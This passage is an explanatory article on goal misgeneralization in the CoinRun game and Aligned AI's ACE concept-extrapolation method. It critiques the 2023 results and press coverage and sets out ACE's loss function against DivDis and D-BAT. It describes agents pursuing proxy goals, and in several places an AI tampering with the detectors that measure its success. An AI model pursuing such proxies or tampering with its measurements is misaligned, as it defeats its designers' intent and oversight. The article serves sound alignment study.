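# Aligned AI's ACE result on the CoinRun test of goal misgeneralization

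## Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun and Aligned AI's plan to solve it

In September 2023, Aligned AI, an Oxford startup, announced that it had solved a standard test of goal misgeneralization. This failure occurs when an AI agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The test uses a simple video game called CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported in *CoinRun* that an agent built with the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) got the game's coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinarily trained agent.

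CoinRun is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The designers choose a reward, a number the agent receives as it acts. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to increase the total reward. This does not guarantee that a policy that earns reward in training will still earn it under distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards.

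Most earlier research on distribution shift dealt with incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. It may lose its capabilities, as a CoinRun agent does in their conference slides when they alter the contrast of its input image, or it may keep its capabilities but pursue the wrong goal. They considered the second failure potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

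### The coin at the end of the level

Karl Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels. In each one, the agent starts at the far left and has to get past lava and moving monsters to reach a single coin, which is the only source of reward. The level ends if the agent hits an obstacle or after 1,000 time steps.

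In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues kept it there while they trained neural networks on the game's pixels with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested the networks on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot.

The agents played well, dodging monsters and jumping gaps to reach the right-hand wall, but they generally ignored the coin. They did so in repeated training runs with different random seeds. The reward had been correct throughout, and the agents scored badly on the same reward that had trained them. This separates the result from the better-known problem of reward misspecification, in which designers write down the wrong reward and the agent scores highly on it.

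An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely. Accidental hits complicate any attempt to score the test by counting coins, including Aligned AI's.

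Langosco and colleagues then added some levels with randomly placed coins to the training set. Just 2% of such levels greatly improved the agent's generalization, and larger shares improved it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied the range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

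A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a wider and wider region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In any game, this remedy also requires someone to suspect in advance that two features, such as the coin and the wall in CoinRun, might separate, and to supply rewards on levels where they do. Aligned AI tried to solve the harder version of the problem, with no rewarded examples of such levels.

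The original agent's goal is also less clear than it first appears. Proximal Policy Optimization trains two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic assigned high value to the end of the level, where the wall stands. Then they made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. "Reach the right end" is a fair label for the agent's proxy goal, but "keep moving right" describes the actor's behaviour better, and the two can't be distinguished on ordinary levels.

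### Why the training rewards cannot settle the matter

Call the intended reward R ("get the coin") and the proxy reward R′ ("reach the right end"). Write π for the policy the agent follows, and π(R) and π(R′) for the policies that would earn the most under each reward. Armstrong and colleagues, adapting the definition in Langosco and colleagues, count an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if there is some R′ for which:

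- on the training levels, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R);
- on the test levels, π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R).

The agent behaves like an R′-maximizer on both the training and test levels. An R-maximizer would behave the same way on the training levels, so the discrepancy shows only on the test levels.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization probabilistically, by comparing whether the agent's path through a level is better explained by a policy optimizing some reward or by an unoptimized "device". If the agent earns little reward and the first explanation fits better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they could calculate the probabilities exactly. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to its target's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes intractable in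 larger environments, so in CoinRun researchers infer the goal from the agent's behavior.

More training levels of the same kind would not help. On every one of them the agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the right end, so R and R′ pay out at the same moments and in the same amounts. Any quantity that the training algorithm computes from those payments is then identical under the two rewards. In Bayesian terms, if D is the whole record of training, then P(D | R) = P(D | R′), and it follows that

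P(R | D) / P(R′ | D) = P(R) / P(R′).

The odds between the two goals are the same after training as before it, whether the record covers a hundred levels or a hundred million. Which goal the network learns therefore depends on its bias and that of its training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that rest on simpler features, or that give more frequent feedback than the real objective. Moving right appears to be easier to learn than getting the coin.

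In another of their mazes, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with both seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on which goal the designers had in mind.

Determining which goal is correct requires more information, such as a rewarded level with the coin in the middle or a person who says which goal was meant. Unrewarded test levels cannot show which goal is correct, but they do show that there are two to choose between, and Aligned AI's plan begins from that.

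### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the general form of this problem "model splintering" in 2020. In a September 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described it as what happens when the features or concepts on which somebody has built a goal break down. His favoured examples come from physics. The Newtonian concepts of mass and energy made sense until measurements showed that light travels at the same speed however the observer moves. Physicists then had to carry those concepts over into relativity, where they are not quite the same but still recognizably related to the old ones.

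Armstrong calls this carrying-over "concept extrapolation". He puts every case on one continuum, from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to wholesale changes in the picture of reality. A concept may have one natural extension or several. "Temperature", for example, now means both a precise quantity in thermodynamics and the feeling that it is hot today. In a post of definitions, Armstrong and Gorman add two narrower terms, "value splintering" and "value extrapolation", for cases where the concept is itself a goal or a reward. CoinRun is one of these cases. The coin and the right end of the level are effectively one feature in the training levels, but the test levels separate them, so the reward can be extended to either the coin or the right end.

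On AXRP, Armstrong explains why there are two features to separate rather than hundreds, using a toy task in which each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, since every curve of every digit predicts the label perfectly. The unlabelled data determine which distinctions are useful. If they include images with a zero above a one, the useful division is between top and bottom. If they include images in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, a different division is useful.

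Armstrong has also set out a formal version, in which a world model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values, and mappings connect one model to the next. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that it was easy to construct toy cases in which extrapolation succeeded and others in which it failed, and that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. He saw the difficulty of extrapolating human values as "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one". This helps explain why a company with ambitions about superintelligence was working on labelled pictures and platform games.

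### The two-step plan

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), writing from outside the company, described the plan in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* as maintaining a set of all the extrapolations of the reward data that are consistent with training, then picking a safe one. Their example is an image classifier trained on pictures of lions in the desert and huskies in the snow. A good extrapolation algorithm would produce one classifier that sorts by animal and another that sorts by background, so that the correct one is sure to be among the candidates. But Armstrong told Filan that he wanted only some of the adequate extrapolations, not all of them, and that the space of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing.

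In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested both steps by recreating an old, probably apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They fine-tuned an image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on new ones, because it had learned to classify them by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures to produce a second hypothesis about what the labels meant, and a classifier based on it. To choose between the hypotheses, a person needed to look at only the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most.

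That is the first way to carry out step two, and it uses human attention efficiently. Aligned AI pointed out in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* that the person's answer not only labels one odd image but also identifies the objective the algorithm should have been learning. But Armstrong called asking a human a "practical stopgap for current systems" and said it would not work in the end.

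The other way is for the agent to act cautiously, so that it does reasonably well under every candidate goal. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a March 2022 question-and-answer thread, Armstrong imagined showing a powerful AI videos of happy people, hoping it would preserve a world with happy people. Making more such videos would fit that training better than making more people happy. An AI that pursued both possible goals would be safer than one that pursued only the videos. On AXRP, he suggested combining candidate goals with a sum of logarithms, which gives diminishing returns to each goal and so discourages the agent from sacrificing one entirely to another. This fails when the goals are strict opposites, and he called it a placeholder more than a full method.

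Armstrong thought that critics worried too much about the second step. He saw getting the right extrapolation among the candidates as one of the bigger challenges. Once an AI is unsure whether its goal is videos of happy humans or actual happy humans, he said, most of the problem is solved. On this view, CoinRun mainly tests whether an algorithm can generate the hypothesis "get the coin" when "go right" already explains every reward it has received.

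### Why Armstrong puts it at the centre

Armstrong said he saw concept extrapolation as "the very center" of preventing disaster from AI. He treats a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in the AI's model of the world. He argues that if the goal's definition stays the same while the model changes, the AI will at some point pursue the wrong thing, and by then it will be better at pursuing it. In his view, goals that change along with the model would solve part of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act as people intend. A stronger claim, in the March 2022 thread, was that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

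Armstrong and Gorman support this by applying the idea to other safety proposals, including one that limits an AI's side effects by penalizing changes in its ability to achieve various goals. This measure tracks side effects in typical situations but not in unusual ones. Another familiar worry is that an AI will tamper with the detectors measuring its success, so that the readings no longer correspond to anything its designers wanted. Both problems can be described as splintering, and a general method of extrapolation would help with both. But describing many problems in the same way does not show that one algorithm can solve them, and the "almost sufficient" claim depends on having that algorithm.

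Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI to look for it. Gorman was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong, according to Fortune (2023). The company launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page. In the March thread, the founders said they had chosen a business over a charity because, although the large laboratories might well build alignment research into their own systems, somebody had to get it to everybody else.

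Aligned AI started with image classification because it seemed easier and had some commercial uses. The company was aiming to extend the work to reinforcement learning. Armstrong told Filan in September 2022 that they had considered CoinRun and that he thought their methods would work there.

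## The 2023 CoinRun experiment and what its numbers show

Armstrong told Filan that Aligned AI's methods should work on CoinRun, and a year later the company published a test. Armstrong and colleagues compared four agents, two of which used ACE, on levels with the coin in a random place.

### How the agents trained

Aligned AI's researchers first reproduced the original failure. Following the recipe of Langosco and colleagues, they trained a standard agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right end. Then they ran it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places and counted how often it got the coin. To allow for coins hit by accident, they also scored a baseline, an untrained program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right.

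The ACE agent also started on levels with the coin at the right end, where it learned which situations brought a reward. Its data consisted of pairs of successive images, because a single frame doesn't show the character's momentum. A bar across the top encoded the agent's action as a shade of grey.

The agent then explored 50 test levels, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. This gave it at most 2,500 steps of new experience, none of it rewarded. The game allows 1,000 steps per level, but an agent can get well into a level in 50. In a sample run in *Goal Misgeneralization*, DeepMind's agent has almost reached a coin in the middle of the level by step 36.

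ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ corresponded to the proxy reward, "reach the right end", and R₁ to the intended reward, "get the coin".

Armstrong and colleagues used the candidates in two ways. For the main ACE agent, a person looked at two images, each typical of what one candidate scored highly, and chose the one that showed the right behaviour. This selected R₁. The agent then trained on test levels for another 100,000 time steps, using R₁ in place of the game's rewards, which it did not receive. The other ACE agent, which they call "prudent", maximized the average of R₀ and R₁ without a person choosing between them.

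| Agent | Coins collected | Points above baseline | Coins missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement (baseline) | 55.50% | – | 44.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 40.87% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 34.58% |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 28.30% |

### The four-fold improvement

Armstrong and colleagues call the best score a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They subtract the baseline, which is the random program's score, from both agents' scores. This leaves 16.20 points against 3.63, a ratio of about 4.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. With the same two agents, the improvement would have been 2.4-fold if the random program had collected 50% of the coins and twelve-fold if it had collected 58%.

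Random rightward movement is also only a rough estimate of how many coins an agent that ignores them would collect. A random program dies where a trained agent survives, so it probably passes fewer coins. Langosco and colleagues used a closer comparison, a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible. The DeepMind researchers did the same in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. If that were also true of Aligned AI's standard agent, its lead over a coin-blind version of itself would be close to zero. The improvement ratio would then be very large, even though the number of coins the ACE agent collected had not changed.

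Direct comparisons between the two agents avoid this problem. The ACE agent with the human choice got the coin 12.57 percentage points more often than the standard agent and missed about 31% fewer coins. Chance differences in the test levels can't explain a gap that large, because with 50,000 levels the standard error of each score is only about 0.2 points.

The scores are hard to compare with those in the original study. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their standard agent's score is quite different from the earlier one. They cite one of the original researchers, who confirmed that the earlier team had used a different baseline but considered Aligned AI's scoring method reasonable. The two teams also counted different things. Langosco and colleagues recorded goal misgeneralization only when an agent missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. They treated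 dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, which they measured separately on the training levels. Aligned AI counted only the coins collected, so an agent that died on its way to the coin scored the same as one that ran past it.

### The coins that the ACE agent still missed

The ACE agent missed 28.30% of the coins, and whether it "solved" goal misgeneralization in this game depends partly on why. Under the definition that Armstrong and colleagues use, an agent that heads for every coin but sometimes dies on the way has the right goal and imperfect skill, so it has not misgeneralized. "Solved" would be fair if most of the misses were of this kind, but not if the agent was still running past many of the coins. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of miss.

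It would also help to know how many coins a good agent can collect on these levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, reports that, given enough levels and training time, its algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for every level. That suggests 71.70% leaves plenty of room for improvement, although the paper describes the ordinary game, and a randomly placed coin may be harder to get because the agent may have to turn back for it.

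The direct way to estimate the highest achievable score is to train an agent on the test levels with the true reward. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained such an agent as an expert that a weaker agent could consult. Armstrong and colleagues report no such agent, so it is unknown how much of the possible improvement ACE achieved. Even an expert's score would be only an approximate ceiling. When Trinh and colleagues trained a controller on the test levels to choose at each step between the expert's action and the weaker agent's, the combination did better than the expert alone.

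### Two filmed levels

An agent that merely survives longer will run into more coins, so a higher coin count does not by itself show that an agent is seeking them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked at how the agents behaved, and they present two levels as examples.

In one level, the standard agent ends up jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent goes back and gets the coin. This is good evidence that the two agents have different goals, because neither a policy of moving right nor greater skill at dodging monsters would make the ACE agent go back.

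The other level has monsters near the coin. The standard agent stays stuck on the left, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the standard agent wants to get past the monsters and continue right, whereas the monsters no longer matter to the ACE agent once it has its reward. They describe the standard agent as "too afraid" to go near the monsters, and apologize for the anthropomorphism. Their explanation is plausible, but the standard agent also fails at its proxy goal here, because it never reaches the right end. Under Langosco and colleagues' scheme, getting stuck is a capability failure. The ACE agent may have done better because it had a different goal, or because it had practised on levels of this kind.

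Two levels out of 50,000 can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how often each agent turned back for a coin it had passed, which would have been stronger evidence about the agents' goals than the total number of coins collected.

### Practice on the test levels and other missing controls

Before evaluation, the ACE agent had explored 50 test levels and then trained on more, while the standard agent had never seen one. The ACE agent's advantage could therefore come from its new reward, its extra practice, or both.

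Practice on the test levels could help an agent whatever its reward. On the training levels, for example, the coin sits beside the right-hand wall and the level ends when the agent gets it, so the agent never has to learn what to do at the wall when no coin is there. This lack of experience may partly explain why the standard agent jumps endlessly.

A simple control would be to train the standard agent for 100,000 more steps on test levels with the proxy candidate, R₀, as its reward. If its score stayed near 59%, the improvement would be due to R₁. If it rose substantially, the extra practice would explain some of the improvement. Armstrong and colleagues do not report this experiment. The extra training was only 1/2,000 as long as the standard agent's original 200 million steps, but even brief further training can noticeably change how a network behaves.

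The prudent agent partly fills the gap. Armstrong and colleagues do not say how long it trained on the test levels, but if it trained for as long as the main ACE agent, the two differed only in their rewards. The 6.28 points between them would then come from replacing the average of the two candidate rewards with R₁ alone, which would be fairly strong evidence that the reward mattered. The prudent agent's own lead of 6.29 points over the standard agent would still reflect both its reward and its practice on the test levels.

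Each agent also has only one score, with no sign of repeated training runs. The standard error of 0.2 points accounts for random variation in the test levels but not in training, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different random seeds. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* averaged its CoinRun results over ten seeds. Repeated runs of ACE would be most useful for showing how often one of the two candidates corresponds to getting the coin. If both candidates sometimes ignored the coin, a person choosing between them would have no correct option in those cases.

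Armstrong and colleagues did not compare ACE with a rival method either. They cite DivDis, which trains one network to make several different predictions on unlabelled data, but say that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied such methods to reinforcement learning, so a comparison would have required adapting one. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether another method of this type would also have found the coin.

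### What "no new reward information" means

The game never rewarded the agent on a test level, but the person who chose between the two images provided information about the reward, and the 71.70% score depended on that information. Armstrong and colleagues' statement in their abstract that the agent "uses no new reward information in the new environment" is therefore true only of rewards from the game.

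Armstrong and colleagues describe the information ACE received as a single bit, which is accurate for a choice between two options. Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced misgeneralization by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, which would be 2,000 rewarded levels in a set of 100,000. ACE needed 50 unrewarded levels and one answer. One bit was enough only because ACE had already narrowed the possible goals to two, including the right one. If the result holds up across repeated runs, that narrowing is most of the achievement.

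With no human choosing between the candidates, ACE's prudent agent scored 65.42%, almost exactly halfway between the standard agent and the main ACE agent. Picking a candidate at random might do about as well on average, if an agent trained on R₀ scored roughly the same as the standard agent. But a random pick would give the agent entirely the wrong goal half the time, whereas the prudent agent always gives the coin some weight.

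The rules of the game may have limited the prudent agent's performance. In ordinary CoinRun, collecting the coin ends the level. If Aligned AI kept that rule, an agent that took the coin first would lose its chance at the reward for reaching the right end. To earn both rewards, an agent would have to go to the right end and then return for the coin, a longer and more dangerous trip than going straight to the coin.

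Armstrong and colleagues write in a footnote that the agent will ultimately be able to select the correct reward itself, without a human choosing it, but they leave this to subsequent papers.

### The account in the press

Aligned AI did not mention the human choice in its press release. The company announced that it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, although Langosco and colleagues had not set a passing score. It also wrote that ACE "figures out to go for the coin, even without new reward information", as a human would. The prudent agent comes closest to this description, since it pursued the coin without being told to, but it also pursued the right end of the level.

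In the experiment that Armstrong and colleagues describe, ACE proposed two goals and a person chose between them. Jeremy Kahn (2023) instead reported in Fortune that the agent learned the correct objective by itself after 50 examples. He wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses about its objective, tests which one better accounts for the new data, and repeats the process until it finds an objective that fits. But the new levels contained no rewards, so testing the hypotheses against them could not have shown which goal was correct.

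Kahn also wrote that the "previous best AI software" got the coin 59% of the time, only about 4% better than random actions. The 59% was the score of a standard agent that Aligned AI itself had trained to reproduce the failure, not the best result from an earlier attempt to fix it. The "random actions" were all moves to the right, which reach many coins because every level starts at the far left.

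Armstrong told Kahn he had seen good progress with even half of the 50 examples. The company's aim was "zero-shot" learning, in which a system works out the right objective the first time it encounters data unlike its training data. Kahn gave the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road in 2018. According to Kahn, its training data had shown pedestrians only in crosswalks, so the software had learned to detect crosswalks instead of people. A car in that situation has no time to collect 50 examples, or to show somebody two pictures and wait for an answer.

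Kahn cautioned that the achievement still had to hold up in real-world testing. He also reported that Aligned AI had recently closed a $730,000 round of angel funding at a valuation of $24 million. Gorman said that a patent for ACE was pending.

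## What has been published about how ACE works

Aligned AI began reporting scores for its algorithm in 2022 but did not publish a loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize, until September 2025. The paper containing it covers classifiers and includes no experiment on CoinRun.

### HappyFaces and an unpublished method

In 2022 the company released HappyFaces, a collection of photographs it introduced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each photograph shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled photographs, the smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and the others always say "SAD". This is a complete spurious correlation, like the one between the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun's training levels. The unlabelled photographs include all four combinations of word and expression. An algorithm has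 to use them to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate concepts disagree. In HappyFaces, these are the photographs in which the word and the face conflict. A low mix rate makes the test harder because the algorithm has fewer photographs that distinguish the two features.

The company scored algorithms by the average accuracy of their two classifiers on photographs split evenly among the four combinations. A score of 0.75 means little, since two copies of a classifier that identifies the word would be right on every word and half of the expressions. At a mix rate of 10%, Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 for its own method, which it called "extrapolate" and described only as "to be published". The average score for mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903. The company had also made a variant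 for low mix rates and did not specify which of the two produced these scores.

It compared both with DivDis, which it said tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. The official average covers mix rates only up to 30%, so it leaves out the conditions that suit DivDis. This is defensible because a deployed system would probably meet conflicting cases only rarely at first, but it means the scores show an advantage over DivDis at low mix rates, not in general.

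A commenter named Koen objected that the task looked more like clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups, than coping with a new setting. He sketched a simple solution that sorts the unlabelled photographs into four clusters, then uses the labelled ones to find out which two clusters are "happy" and "sad". The other two clusters contain the conflicting photographs, and each of the two ways to divide them between "happy" and "sad" gives one of the required classifiers. Koen didn't expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels, but he thought a semi-supervised version, which uses them, would do better.

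Koen describes the structure correctly, but real photographs can also cluster by lighting, age or camera angle, and the labels rule those groupings out. Aligned AI did not answer the clustering point directly. Koen had also said that, as a customer, he would want a safety product to have knowledge of its subject built in. The company agreed and replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of a different tool, which would monitor a deployed model and help its engineers when features splintered. Koen called that a good way to frame it.

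Outsiders could attempt the task but could not examine Aligned AI's solution. In early 2023, EffiSciences, a French group, ran a hackathon on the same kind of problem.

### From "forthcoming" to "proprietary"

A reader of the tank-detector demonstration by Leask and colleagues asked how the method worked, saying he didn't know what to take from the post without that explanation. He was told that the details would be in a forthcoming paper and that people could sign up to test the software.

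In the CoinRun paper of September 2023, Armstrong and colleagues described ACE's inputs and outputs but gave no loss function and did not explain how ACE turns one into the other. They called it "a proprietary algorithm that can use unlabeled data and diversification". Diversification means training several models to rely on different features and then picking one. When Aligned AI announced the result, it promised that the algorithm and various demos would soon be available for testing.

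*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of ACE. It gives a loss function, training settings and tests against rival methods. The patent was still pending when the paper came out. The paper has no link to code for ACE, and the only code release it mentions, "pending acceptance", is for some supporting models in a side experiment. An outsider could rebuild the 2025 classifier from the paper's description, but could not rerun the 2023 CoinRun agent.

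### DivDis and D-BAT

Two other groups had already published methods for the same problem in February 2022. Lee, Yao and Finn introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) and released its code. DivDis trains one neural network with several "heads", output layers that each make their own prediction. Every head must predict the labels correctly on the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, it penalizes the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

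Lee and colleagues used statistical independence instead of simply rewarding disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on the new data disagrees with it completely but relies on the same feature. Independence rules this out, since each head's answer could be perfectly predicted from the other's.

Once the heads differ, DivDis chooses between them by getting the true labels for the unlabelled examples on which they disagree most and keeping the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, although one was enough in some experiments. Aligned AI later offered a person a similar choice between two pictures in CoinRun.

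Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on complete spurious correlations. They used Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures in which a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds whatever the background. They removed the exceptions from the labelled pictures, so that waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. Accuracy on each method's worst combination of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis and 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. So separating two perfectly correlated features was already possible, with public code, before Aligned AI announced its CoinRun result. ACE's possible contribution for classifiers was better performance under conditions that DivDis handled badly.

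Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach, called D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree*. They train one model in the usual way, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. If the first model recognizes a crane by one simple feature, for example, the second has to use another, such as its beak or red throat pouch. The researchers had tried training both models at once but found it unstable.

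Each method works best at a particular mix rate. Suppose HappyFaces has a mix rate of 10%, with happy and sad equally common among both the words and the expressions. The correct pair of classifiers then agrees on 90% of the unlabelled photographs. Their answers have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 1, so DivDis penalizes the pair it is supposed to find. D-BAT also penalizes the pair, because it trains the classifiers to disagree on every photograph.

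Daniels and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a loss function "proper" if no pair of classifiers gets a lower loss on the unlabelled data than the correct pair. DivDis is proper only at the mix rate where the two features are statistically independent, which is 0.5 if both are evenly balanced. D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, where the features conflict in every unlabelled example. In practice, a method can still work at other mix rates if researchers give the disagreement penalty a small weight. Daniels and colleagues report that D-BAT's creators found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

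*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024), a study of DivDis and D-BAT by another group, also found that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

### The ACE loss function

ACE trains its heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled examples. The user guesses a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of these examples on which the two concepts differ. ACE then finds the examples on which its heads are already closest to disagreeing and trains the heads to disagree on them more confidently. It applies no disagreement penalty to the rest.

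With two heads and two possible labels, 0 and 1, the heads can disagree in two ways. Call these groups (0,1), where the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, and (1,0), where the answers are reversed. If the heads give label 1 probabilities of a and b for some image, its scores are

- (0,1) score = (1 − a) × b
- (1,0) score = a × (1 − b).

ACE ranks the unlabelled images by each score and selects the top k in each group, where k is the number of images multiplied by that group's share of the bound, rounded down. In simplified form, the total loss is

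L = L₁ + L₂ + λ × (1/N) × [ Σ₍₀,₁₎ −log((1 − a) × b) + Σ₍₁,₀₎ −log(a × (1 − b)) ].

L₁ and L₂ are the two heads' ordinary losses on the labelled data, N is the number of unlabelled images, and each sum includes only the images selected for that group. The weight λ sets how much disagreement matters relative to getting the labels right.

With 10 unlabelled images and a bound of 0.2 divided equally between the groups, ACE selects one image for each group. If the two heads give label 1 a probability of 0.3 and 0.8, respectively, for the best (0,1) candidate, that image's score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and its loss is −ln 0.56, or about 0.58. Training can reduce the loss by moving the first head's probability towards 0 and the second's towards 1. At 0.05 and 0.95, the loss would be about 0.10.

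If both heads give label 1 a probability of 0.9 on another of the 10 images, that image's (0,1) score is only 0.09, so ACE doesn't select it and the heads can keep agreeing on it. D-BAT would give the same image a penalty of about 1.71, compared with 0.48 for the first image. Its penalty is largest where the models agree most confidently, which at a low mix rate is usually where they should agree.

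ACE's loss is proper, meaning that the correct pair of heads achieves the lowest possible loss, as long as the bound for each group is no higher than the true share of images in that group. A proper loss isn't necessarily useful. Ordinary training is proper too, because the correct pair fits the labels perfectly, but so do two copies of the same shortcut. With a bound of zero, ACE is ordinary training with two heads. Users therefore want each bound to be as high as possible without exceeding the true share, which they generally don't know.

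Daniels and colleagues start the bound at zero and raise it steadily during training. This greatly improved the results when the final bound was 0.5 but the true mix rate was low, presumably because they could keep a version of the network from before the bound rose too far. They also score the two disagreement groups separately on balanced datasets but combine them on unbalanced ones, and this choice had a large effect. In the Waterbirds test data, for example, 40% of pictures fall into one group and 10% into the other. A bound of 0.5 split equally would require 25% from each, more than the smaller group contains. Somebody using ACE on new data would have to know or guess whether the two groups were balanced.

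### Results for classifiers

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets with complete spurious correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. The datasets were a grid of points, two collections of handwritten digits joined to other pictures, Waterbirds, photographs of celebrities, and pairs of sentences. The researchers ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, used three random seeds for each test, and measured how well the two heads recovered both features.

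ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT did worse when the mix rate differed from the one that suits them, as expected from the proofs. On the three more realistic datasets (birds, celebrities and sentences), ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method in worst-group accuracy across the range of mix rates.

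The grid is an easier test than it may seem, because Daniels and colleagues packed their points into a tight cluster in the middle of each quadrant, whereas Lee and colleagues had spread theirs across the quadrants. This layout is close to the four-cluster problem Koen described. The results on photographs and text are better evidence that ACE can do more than separate obvious clusters.

In a separate test, Daniels and colleagues used the original Waterbirds, whose labelled pictures include some exceptions to the usual backgrounds. The correlation is therefore incomplete, and even ordinary training has some evidence about which feature matters. These are the percentages of test pictures that each method classified correctly, with the spread across runs:

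| Method | Bird type | Background | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 and DivDis are too close to separate on bird type, the intended task. ACE did clearly better on the background, scoring 90.7% to DivDis's 72.9%. This advantage matters for concept extrapolation, which needs both candidates to be good because nobody yet knows which one is correct. It would not help somebody who only wanted a bird classifier.

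The bound made a large difference. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group score was only slightly above ordinary training's and well below DivDis's. The Waterbirds test data have a mix rate of 0.5, and the bound in the better version of ACE matched this rate exactly.

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on detecting when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. ACE outperformed DivDis but did not outperform the best existing method, which used measurements that ACE did not use.

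### Choosing the bound, and disagreement about the wrong thing

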